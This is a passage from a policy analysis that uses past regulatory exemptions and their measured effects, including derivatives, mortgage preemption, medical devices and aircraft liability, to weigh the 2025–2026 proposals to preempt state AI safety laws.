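| 2016 | Permanent | Older state taxes had to end by June 30, 2020 |

The ban lapsed twice before Congress renewed it. The second lapse lasted about 13 months. The Senate passed the permanent version 75 to 20 as part of a trade law, The Tax Adviser reports.

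The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End* puts the lost revenue at $6.5 billion a year, which is an upper limit. The seven states that still taxed internet access together collected about $563 million a year. They held about 15 percent of the US population, so collecting the same amount per person nationwide would raise roughly $3.6 billion. Even that is probably too high, because several states gave up their taxes voluntarily and California adopted its own ban in 1999. GAO's *Internet Access Tax Moratorium* (2006) concluded that the effect on revenue would vary by state.

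There is little evidence that the ban put many more people online. A 6 percent sales tax on a $40 bill adds $2.40 a month, and in a 2013 survey only about 6 percent of people who did not use the internet gave the cost of access as the reason. In a second 2006 report, GAO compared households in states with and without an access tax and found no effect on broadband adoption at the usual 5 percent significance level. There were signs of an effect under a weaker test, but GAO could not separate it from other differences between the states. The better argument for the ban is simplicity, because without it an internet provider could face thousands of local tax jurisdictions.

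The act blocked taxes rather than safety rules. This cost state and local governments money but injured no one, so the act's record is no evidence about the danger of suspending safety laws. The act is still the closest precedent in form, because Congress paused state action on a new technology for a fixed period, protected some older state laws and supplied no federal rule. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws cite it for this reason. Such a pause can also change over time, as this one did when Congress eventually ended the protection for older state taxes but kept the ban.

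### The derivatives law of 2000

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or an interest rate. Exchanges list standard derivatives, while banks and large companies negotiate others privately, or "over the counter." Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in 1974 to oversee derivatives trading, according to Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. Federal law generally required futures contracts to trade on an exchange, but it was unclear whether this rule covered swaps, which are private agreements to exchange payments. If it did, the losing side of a swap could call the contract illegal and refuse to pay.

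In 1998 the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, considered asking the public whether the private derivatives market needed more rules. Lawrence Summers, then a senior Treasury official, called her to object, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, by the government watchdog group POGO, includes documents describing draft legislation that would have barred the CFTC from writing any rule on the subject until after fiscal year 2000. One White House adviser commented that the Treasury seemed to want "to protect the traders from regulation." Congress settled on a pause of about six months.

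That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged for banks to rescue it. A working group of federal regulators nevertheless recommended in 1999 that Congress exclude most swaps from regulation.

Congress did so in December 2000. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act took most contracts between banks, large companies and wealthy investors out of the CFTC's reach. It also overrode state gambling laws and laws against bucket shops, businesses where customers in the early 1900s bet on stock prices without buying stock. A state might otherwise have treated a swap as an illegal bet. General state laws against fraud still applied.

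Supporters wanted to make the contracts enforceable and keep the business from moving to London. They also argued that the traders were sophisticated enough to protect themselves, but a big enough failure also hurts people who never signed a contract.

The Bank for International Settlements counted $95 trillion in over-the-counter derivatives contracts worldwide at the end of 2000 and $673 trillion in June 2008. The market grew about 30 percent a year over that period, compared with about 12 percent a year in the two and a half years before the act. These totals measure the sums on which payments are calculated, which are far larger than the amounts at risk. The contracts' gross market value, a closer measure of the amounts at risk, rose from $3.2 trillion to $20.3 trillion. The act cannot explain all of the growth, because much of the trading took place in London under British law.

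The most damaging contracts were credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. An insurer must hold reserves against such losses, but no regulator required the same of a company that sold swaps. The insurance group AIG sold swaps on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage-related investments through a subsidiary. In September 2008 AIG could not meet demands for collateral, and the government eventually committed about $182 billion to rescue it. AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, did not understand or limit the risk in time.

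The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, concluded in January 2011 that the 2000 act had been a key turning point on the way to the crisis. Six of the ten commissioners supported the report, including Born, who was judging a law that had ended her own effort to regulate derivatives. In a later article, Born (2013) blamed the crisis on thirty years of deregulatory pressure. Greenberger (2010), who had worked under Born at the CFTC, argued in a paper for the commission that credit default swaps played a key role in the meltdown. Gensler (2010) also testified to the commission that derivatives had played "a central role." His view carries some extra weight because he had supported the 2000 act as a Treasury official.

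In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, three of the four dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes, starting with a worldwide credit bubble. They rejected as too simple the claims that too little or too much regulation caused the crisis, and pointed out that banks failed in European countries with different rules. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy for encouraging risky mortgages. In *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011), he complained that the majority had written a narrative instead of identifying a cause.

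The 2000 act helps explain why AIG could promise to cover losses on bad mortgages without setting money aside, but not why lenders made so many of those mortgages. Even without the act, the CFTC might not have written rules, since Born left in 1999 and her successor supported the exclusion, and state gambling laws had not stopped the market from reaching $95 trillion. The act's clearest effect was that a later CFTC chair who wanted to regulate swaps could not do so without Congress.

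Congress reversed course in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, about nine and a half years after the exclusion and 22 months after the AIG rescue. The act required traders to report swaps, send many of them through clearinghouses that guarantee payment, and post collateral on many of the rest. It still barred states from regulating swaps as insurance, but swaps were now subject to federal rules.

### The banking rule of 2004

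The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, exempted them from state mortgage laws by regulation, without a vote in Congress. The evidence on this exemption is the strongest of the three because competing lenders in the same places still had to follow state law.

A 1994 federal law restricted abusive mortgages, but its rate and fee thresholds were so high that it covered only about 1 percent of subprime loans, which go mainly to borrowers with weak credit. North Carolina passed a stricter law in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had one. These laws limited features such as penalties for paying a loan off early, and some required lenders to check that borrowers could repay. Ding and Quercia studied 1.2 million loans and found that such laws were associated with 13 percent fewer prepayment penalties. *Federal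 Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel and McCoy 2012) describes how lenders organized against the state and local laws.

The OCC (2004) argued that multiple state laws raised costs, which banks would pass on to customers or avoid by dropping products. It saw "scant evidence" of predatory lending by regulated banks. It also barred national banks from unfair or deceptive practices and from making consumer loans based mainly on the value of the property they could seize. In its *Preemption Final Rule Questions and Answers* (2004), the OCC said its action would "not leave a void." State contract and tort law still applied to the banks.

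Some evidence supported the OCC's position. *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (Whalen 2004), a study by the agency itself, inferred from share prices that state lending laws were a proportionately greater burden on smaller multistate companies. Other researchers found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. But a financially sound bank can still sell loans that are bad for its customers, and the OCC's broad standard, unlike the state laws, did not limit particular terms such as prepayment penalties.

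The OCC also had an interest in the outcome, because the banks it supervises fund it through fees. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters in 2004. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, reports that national banks' share of subprime lending in states with strict laws rose from 9 to 20 percent between 2004 and 2007.

### Comparing exempt and non-exempt lenders

Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, followed about 1.1 million mortgages made from 2002 through 2006 and then sold to private investors. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law, in states with and without strong lending laws, adjusting for credit scores, local house prices and unemployment.

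Before the rule, the odds of default on a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan were 0.65 times as high in states with strong laws as in states without them. Afterwards the ratio was about 0.86, an increase of roughly 32 percent. The equivalent ratio for independent companies rose by about 10 percent, which the researchers treated as the market trend. The estimated effect of the exemption is the first increase divided by the second:

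1.32 / 1.10 ≈ 1.20, or 20 percent higher odds of default.

The effect was close to zero for adjustable-rate refinancing, and there was no increase for home purchases. State laws mostly targeted refinancing, which may explain the result for purchases but not the difference between the two types of refinancing. The journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), reports the most robust results for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the earlier version had found almost no effect. Both versions suggest that the exemption increased defaults, but the 20 percent figure is not reliable enough to apply to refinancing in general.

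Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, compared counties instead of lenders. National banks had made as few as 5 percent of the mortgages in some counties and as many as 88 percent in others, so the exemption affected some places much more than others. The researchers measured

(change in high-share counties − change in low-share counties) in states with strong laws, minus the same difference in states without them.

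This subtracts nationwide trends, statewide changes and any general difference in growth between national banks and other lenders. Before 2004 the two groups of counties moved in parallel. Afterwards, annual lending was about 11 percent higher in the most exposed counties than in the least exposed. House prices also grew faster, and employment in local businesses such as shops and restaurants rose by about 2 percent.

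Loan delinquencies in the most exposed counties were about 30 percent lower during the boom and higher by a similar amount during the recession. Easier credit probably let struggling borrowers refinance instead of defaulting, until house prices fell. The growth in lending and jobs was a benefit while it lasted, and reviewers in 2006 might well have judged the exemption a success.

The exemption also seems to have affected lenders it did not cover. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) examined about 7 million loans. After the rule, national banks became about 14 percentage points more likely than other lenders to include prepayment penalties, which appeared in about 30 percent of loans on average. Adding states without strong laws as a control reduced this estimate. Where national banks had a large market share, competitors offered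 more interest-only loans and other risky terms that state law still allowed. The published version, *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, also finds both the increase in penalties and the response by competitors. Comparing exempt and non-exempt lenders may therefore understate the harm, because non-exempt lenders also made riskier loans.

The three studies are not fully independent. They examine the same 2004 rule, and the two by Di Maggio and co-authors use the classification of state laws that Ding and colleagues developed. The loan-level studies also leave out mortgages that banks kept on their own books.

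None of these studies shows that the exemption caused the financial crisis. In the study by Ding and colleagues, national banks' loans defaulted less often than those of independent companies even after 2004, although the independent companies had to follow state law throughout. The Heritage Foundation (2017) argues that deregulation does not explain the crisis and that mortgage lending was never free of regulation. That is a fair account of the crisis as a whole, but it does not contradict the narrower finding that the exemption made lending riskier where state law had been strict.

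### Remaining oversight and the time to reversal

From July 2011, the Dodd-Frank Act also narrowed the banking exemption. Banks' subsidiaries lost the exemption, and the OCC had to show that a state consumer law would significantly interfere with a national bank's powers before overriding the law on that ground. Congress separately required all mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay.

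| State rules blocked | Federal oversight that remained | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on internet access, 1998 | None, but there was no safety risk to oversee | Not reversed |
| Gambling laws as applied to derivatives, 2000 | Supervision of banks, but few limits on other sellers such as AIG | About 9½ years for the federal exclusion; states remain largely shut out |
| Mortgage laws as applied to national banks, 2004 | OCC examinations and a broad lending standard | About 7½ years |
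| Injury suits over approved medical devices, as confirmed in 2008 | FDA review before sale and power over the device afterwards | Not reversed |

The delays had different causes. The CFTC could not regulate swaps until Congress changed the law, which it did only after the crash. The OCC could have withdrawn its own rule at any time, but low delinquencies in 2005 and 2006 gave it little reason to. The warning signs then were in the loan terms, which the rule had barred states from restricting at national banks.

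## Studies with a comparison group

Economists studying the 2004 banking rule could compare exempt lenders with lenders still bound by state law. Most of the evidence on other exemptions comes from case histories, such as the SpaceShipTwo crash or the rise of YouTube, which have no comparison group. Economists have found comparison groups for a few other safety controls, on medical devices, small aircraft, heart stents and financial start-ups.

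### Why case histories mislead

Famous cases are a poor guide to how exemptions usually turn out, because disasters and great successes make news while exempted products that sell modestly and hurt nobody get little attention.

Technologies also improve whether or not the law changes. After Congress limited lawsuits over old small aircraft in 1994, the accident rate fell by about 22 percent in eight years. The economists who studied the law attribute only about half of that drop to it.

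Exempted products differ from regulated ones even before they are exempted. The FDA relaxes its rules for the devices it considers least risky, so a low injury rate afterward does not show that the old rules were unnecessary.

### How difference-in-differences works

The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exempted group with the change in a similar group that stayed under the rule. Suppose Congress exempts electric scooters from a safety rule but leaves electric skateboards under it. The table shows invented figures for injuries per 100,000 riders a year.

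| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooters (exempt) | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Skateboards (still regulated) | 60 | 42 | −18 |

Scooters became safer after the exemption, and they are now slightly safer than skateboards. Both facts seem to favor the exemption. But skateboards improved by more:

(40 − 50) − (42 − 60) = −10 + 18 = 8.

Under this method, the exemption accounts for eight extra injuries per 100,000 riders, assuming that scooter injuries would otherwise have fallen by 18, as skateboard injuries did. If they would instead have fallen by 30 percent, the same percentage as skateboard injuries, they would have reached 35, and the exemption would account for five extra injuries.

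Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the exemption, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. The method also fails if the exemption affects the comparison group, as when mortgage lenders not covered by the banking exemption copied the risky terms of lenders that were.

### Medical devices in lighter classes

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers (2025) studied types of medical device that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class. Twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, went from class III, the strictest, to class II. In 1996 and 1998, the FDA exempted many lower-risk devices from class II review.

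Rogers left out the class III changes that industry had petitioned for. Patent filings rose more than twice as much after those changes as after the others, perhaps because companies petition when they have new products ready. He matched the remaining device types with others that had similar records but stayed in the same class, and linked them to 1.2 million patents, FDA applications, injury reports and insurance claims. The table shows the average for each device type before the change and the estimated effect.

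| Outcome, per device type | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents a year | 8.3, up by 11.6 | 16.5, up by 10.4 (possibly chance) |
| New firms a year | 0.07 applying to the FDA, up by 0.42 | 7.5 filing patents, up by 5.4 |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | About 27% lower |
| Reported hospitalizations a year | 0.25, up by 3.0 | 0.14, down by 1.8 relative to similar devices |

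Some of these effects are less dramatic than they look as percentages. The sixfold increase in new firms in the first column amounts to about one additional new firm per device type every two or three years. The size of the price drop depends on which procedures count as using a device. Rogers used a language model to match procedures to devices, and when he used matches by professional medical coders instead, the drop was about 13 percent.

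Rogers concludes that moving devices from class III to class II did not increase severe injuries, because the estimates were not consistently significant. But he estimated an increase of about three hospitalizations a year for each device type with all three comparison groups, and the increase in his preferred comparison is unlikely to be due to chance. More patients were probably using these devices, since many more were on sale, but he had too little data on their use to calculate an injury rate.

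The estimated fall of 1.8 hospitalizations a year means that reports increased much less for these devices than for similar ones. Hospitalizations could not have fallen by that much, because they averaged only 0.14 a year. Rogers estimates that they were 61 to 71 percent below the level he would have expected. The pattern held for the 15 device types where he could adjust for the number of procedures.

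His main explanation is that deregulation exposed manufacturers to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave makers of many class II devices a defense in court, which they lost when the FDA stopped reviewing their products. Makers whose devices moved from class III to class II kept the defense, and those devices did not become safer. After losing the defense, large companies improved safety more than small ones, which can escape a big judgment through bankruptcy. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost the defense, and safety did not change.

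The timing weakens this account, because the Supreme Court allowed injury suits over a cleared device in 1996, the year of the first class II change. Some makers may therefore have lost protection without any action by the FDA.

The economist Alex Tabarrok prefers another explanation in his Marginal Revolution blog post *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022). Because clearance depends on equivalence to an older device, companies may avoid newer and safer technology. If so, removing the requirement would improve safety through innovation alone. This is plausible, but it does not easily explain why the devices deregulated in 2015 became no safer.

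Rogers also found that older device types fared better. He estimates that moving a device type from class III to class II stops making injuries more severe once the type has existed for about 30 years. For moves to class I, the threshold is about 63 years, but that estimate is shaky because the effect of age was too weak to distinguish from chance when he measured injuries another way. In a 2023 summary, Rogers had suggested that the riskiest class II devices gained most from deregulation, and that extending it could be worth up to $55 billion a year. The newer version places more emphasis on mature products and on companies with enough money to be worth suing.

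### Small aircraft after their 18th birthday

Annual sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Planes last for decades, so a manufacturer could face a suit over one it had built in the 1940s. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most injury suits against the maker of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane is 18 years old. A replacement part has its own 18-year clock.

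*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) examines how owners behave once the law stops them from suing. A company cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a sudden change in accidents at that age probably comes from the people who fly and maintain it. The economists followed 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and compared those above and below the age limit before and after the law, adjusting for model, year of construction and the gradual effects of age.

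A plane had about a 0.74 percent chance of an accident each year, and the loss of the right to sue reduced that chance by about 11 percent. A cruder comparison of yearly totals had suggested a 38 percent reduction. Limiting the analysis to planes that turned 18 after 1994 barely changed the estimate, and the effect disappeared when the analysis assumed that Congress had acted in 1987. In the published version, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012), the estimate rose to 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

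Owners retired old planes sooner and flew less at night. Accidents that investigators blamed entirely on weather come closest to a random sample of pilots, so the economists used them to measure precautions. In these accidents, pilots who could not sue the maker were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

Helland and Tabarrok's study counts accidents per plane, not per hour flown, so some of the gain may come from people flying less and losing the benefit of those flights. In 2008 they found a drop only in minor accidents, which fits badly with their estimate of 58 fewer deaths a year. By 2012 they also reported fewer major accidents in which mechanical failure played no part. Their method cannot show whether companies now build new planes less carefully because their liability will end after 18 years.

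Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that liability costs made new planes expensive, so owners kept old ones. They estimated that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent from 1981 to 2000.

GAO's *General Aviation* (2001) describes a decline in most measures of the industry's activity before the 1994 law and a reversal afterwards. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and the whole American economy did well in the late 1990s.

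### Heart stents under two systems

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a coronary artery open. In the European Union, a private organization certified that a stent was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required proof of effectiveness, usually from a large randomized trial. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares the results of the two systems, using monthly purchases by hundreds of hospitals from 2004 to 2013.

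| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on sale in an average month | 39 | 11 |
| Share with a published trial before sale | 20% | 86% |
| Typical number of patients in those trials | 280 | 1,313 |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe an average of 10 months earlier. European doctors had more stents to choose from but less evidence to guide their choices.

To find out whether trial evidence mattered, Grennan and Town compared stents sold in Europe whose makers were also running large trials for the FDA with stents whose makers were not. Demand for both groups was about equally uncertain at first. Over the next two years, European doctors used the stents being tested in American trials more, and demand for them became more stable, apparently because doctors were learning from the trials. Demand for the other stents changed little. CoStar's European market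 share collapsed after a US trial found it less effective than its rivals.

As a check, Grennan and Town looked at the balloons doctors use to widen arteries, which faced similar rules in the United States and Europe. They found no sign of the same learning.

They then built a model to weigh earlier access against better information. In their model, the best length of testing was at least 16 to 17 months longer than the European requirement and statistically indistinguishable from the American one. More testing could have raised total benefit in Europe by as much as 3 to 7 percent. The gain could reach 15 to 18 percent if doctors learned as much from tracking patients after a product went on sale as from trials, at no extra cost, but in practice they learned almost nothing from ordinary use.

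Grennan and Town inferred these benefits from doctors' choices, not from patients' health. Their model also leaves out how the cost of trials affects what companies try to invent, an effect that Rogers found to be large. Both systems required safety tests, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without them. On an LSE blog, Grennan and Town urged care in applying their results to other products, though they considered Europe's newer, stricter rules a step in the right direction for stents.

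### The British financial sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product on a limited number of customers, for a limited time, under relaxed rules and a regulator's supervision. Like a waiver, it requires the regulator's permission in each case, but the regulator's staff also help the company. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first sandbox in 2015 for financial technology companies. The sandbox accepts firms that have a genuinely new product that could benefit consumers, a test plan and safeguards for customers. A case officer guides each firm through a test of about six months. By 2021, 57 countries had sandboxes.

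Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that firms that entered the British sandbox raised about 15 percent more money afterwards, and their chance of raising any rose by 50 percent. Firms entered in five groups between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers could compare those already admitted with those that would enter later. An earlier version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), also compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered and got almost the same result. The effect was strongest in the first six months and among small, young firms, which suggests that investors treated admission as a sign of quality. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law benefited less, so help with the rules probably mattered too.

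Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* that sandbox firms were larger and more likely to raise money than similar firms, but did no better after entry than before. This suggests that the regulator mostly picked firms that were already promising.

The second study is small, with 38 sandbox firms in its main funding comparison, but chance probably does not explain the disagreement between the two studies. Those firms had raised money in about 20 percent of the quarters before entry, so a 50 percent increase would add 10 percentage points. Hellmann and colleagues estimated a drop of 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about 7. They suggest that part of the gap may come from differences in how the two teams adjusted for firms' characteristics. They also found that more start-ups entered an industry and raised money after a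 sandbox firm did, although the effect appeared in only some of the quarters they examined.

Neither team measured what happened to customers. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. Funding is a poor measure of how customers fared, because investors can profit from a product that costs its users money. A consumer study would need to compare complaints or losses per customer at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox.

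### Which controls remained

Rogers thinks that the threat of lawsuits made medical devices safer, while Helland and Tabarrok found that removing it made flying safer. Both can be right, because different people control the risk. A patient cannot check a ventilator tube, so the maker needs a reason to be careful, whereas a pilot already wants to avoid a crash and can decide not to fly at night.

| Change | Control removed | What remained | Result |
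|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, class III to II | Full FDA approval | FDA clearance, and a defense against lawsuits | No safer, with possibly more hospitalizations |
| Devices, class II to I, 1990s | FDA clearance | Lawsuits, with the makers' defense gone | Fewer serious injuries than expected |
| Devices deregulated in 2015 | FDA clearance | Lawsuits, as before | No clear change |
| Small aircraft over 18 years old | Lawsuits against the maker | FAA rules, and pilots' fear of a crash | Fewer accidents |

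The effect of an exemption therefore depends on which control it removes and whether another control covers the same risk. Prior review did little for low-risk devices whose makers faced lawsuits, but European doctors had no good substitute for the American stent trials. The banking exemption removed state limits on loan terms and left a vague federal standard, and lending became riskier. None of the four bodies of research covers a product that lost prior review, lawsuits and state rules at the same time.

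## The proposals to limit AI regulation, 2025–2026

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of advanced AI models, so most proposals to limit AI regulation have targeted state law. Congress has debated these proposals since May 2025 and enacted none. The first would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without replacing them. The main bills of December 2026 would regulate AI developers federally and let states set stricter rules.

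### The state laws at stake

California, New York and Illinois regulate "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their laws address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The table is based on *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that works on technology law.

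| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework, and a report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Regular filings on who owns the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
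| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

A safety framework describes how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it does if it finds them. The laws mostly let the company decide what the framework contains. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that Elon Musk's company xAI satisfies California's law with a cursory document, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

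Colorado regulates ordinary uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or borrowers. Its 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by such systems. After long resistance from businesses, the legislature replaced it in 2026 with SB 189, which relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must document their systems for the companies that use them. Those companies must tell people when software plays a significant part in a decision about them, and must explain unfavorable decisions.

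### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the year's main tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and localities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems," a term broad enough to cover simple software that scores loan applications. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws with criminal penalties. It created no federal duties for AI companies. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214.

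Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on broadband grants. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Cruz said the condition applied only to a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also endangered the existing $42 billion program.

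Large technology companies lobbied for the moratorium, and its supporters said differing state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who called a ten-year ban too blunt.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the pivotal senator because her state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety, deceptive practices, and people's voices and likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have used that test to challenge almost any of them. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only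 Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against removal.

That margin overstates the opposition, because the compromise had already collapsed and even Cruz voted for removal. The vote showed that senators would not accept a broad ban that came with no federal rules, but it did not show that they opposed all preemption.

### Cruz's waivers from federal rules

In September 2025 Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would relax federal rules instead of state ones. An AI company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a regulation that stood in the way of its product. The company would have to describe the risks and how it planned to reduce them. The agency responsible for the rule would review the request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal. Waivers would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total.

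Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would let companies test products under supervision and show Congress which rules were outdated. Public Citizen objected that it would expose the public to experiments. The bill's weakest point as a safety measure is that the White House could overrule the agency that knows the hazard best. Congress has not passed the bill.

### The defense bill and the executive order

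In November 2025 House leaders tried to attach a new moratorium to the annual defense bill, and the White House was drafting an executive order with a similar aim. Lawmakers who signed a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) opposed both. In early December Republican leaders gave up on adding the moratorium to the bill because they lacked the votes.

President Trump signed the order on December 11. It could not displace state laws by itself, so it directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

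- The attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, for example on the ground that they interfered with interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department was to list burdensome state laws and withhold some remaining broadband money from states that had them.
- Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.

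The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results. It also directed White House advisers to draft federal legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The proposal could not preempt state laws on child safety or government use of AI.

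The executive order's two main tools, lawsuits against states and the withholding of broadband money, both had legal weaknesses. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from other states, which made it harder to argue that a state rule is invalid because it affects companies nationwide. Courts also generally expect Congress, not the president, to set the conditions on federal grants. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an executive order could not preempt state laws. Even so, a state legislature may drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money.

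### The White House framework of March 2026

The legislative proposal, released on March 20, 2026, was a short list of recommendations to Congress. Congress would bar states from regulating AI development, which the proposal described as an interstate matter. States also could not hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it. They would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

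The framework set no end date for the preemption. It proposed that Congress enact some federal protections, mostly for children and artists, but recommended against creating a new AI regulator. It therefore included almost nothing to replace the state laws on catastrophic risk. Blackburn had released her own national framework that month, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined limits on state law with many more duties for companies.

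The administration's position soon shifted. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit security flaws. In June the president signed an order creating a voluntary program to test advanced models before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, a model of the same class, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Bullock argues that this episode shows the government needs a proper statute, because officials had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

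### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined preemption with federal safety duties, and each sponsor made a large concession. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft preserved general laws, common-law suits, and state rules on how people use or deploy AI.

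In return, developers of frontier models would have had federal duties copied largely from California's SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would also have had to hire independent auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body in the Commerce Department, would have licensed the auditors and received $100 million a year. The draft also gave auditors immunity from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This immunity would have made auditors easier to recruit but removed one reason for them to be careful.

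Bullock considers the federal audits a real improvement on the Illinois version. Under both, companies choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors an incentive to be lenient. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write rules to counter this, whereas the federal agency could have set conflict-of-interest standards and revoked licenses. But the federal draft did not clearly specify what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

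Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that fifty different state laws would set the country back against China. The draft also had critics on both sides:

- The House Democrats' AI commission said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment."
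- Some companies opposed it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a law firm's summary.
- The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, as reported in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### What counts as "development"

The main dispute was over how many state laws the draft would block. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that development and deployment cannot be neatly separated. The developer usually has to fix a biased or dangerous model, so a ban on regulating development could defeat laws meant to protect workers and children.

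Bullock reached a similar conclusion from the draft's text. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe to release. Courts have often decided whether a state law is preempted by looking at what it does, not how the state labels it, as the Supreme Court did in its 2012 slaughterhouse ruling. Bullock thought that under this approach the draft would almost certainly have blocked Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have blocked child-safety laws for chatbots if companies could comply only by retraining the model.

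Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, objected that the draft covered only the development of *models*. Building a hiring tool or a chatbot on an existing model is a much broader activity, which states could still have regulated. This is a good answer for most laws on applications, but it is less convincing for a law that a company can obey only by changing the model itself. The phrase "specifically regulating" was also new to preemption law, so it was unclear how a court would read it.

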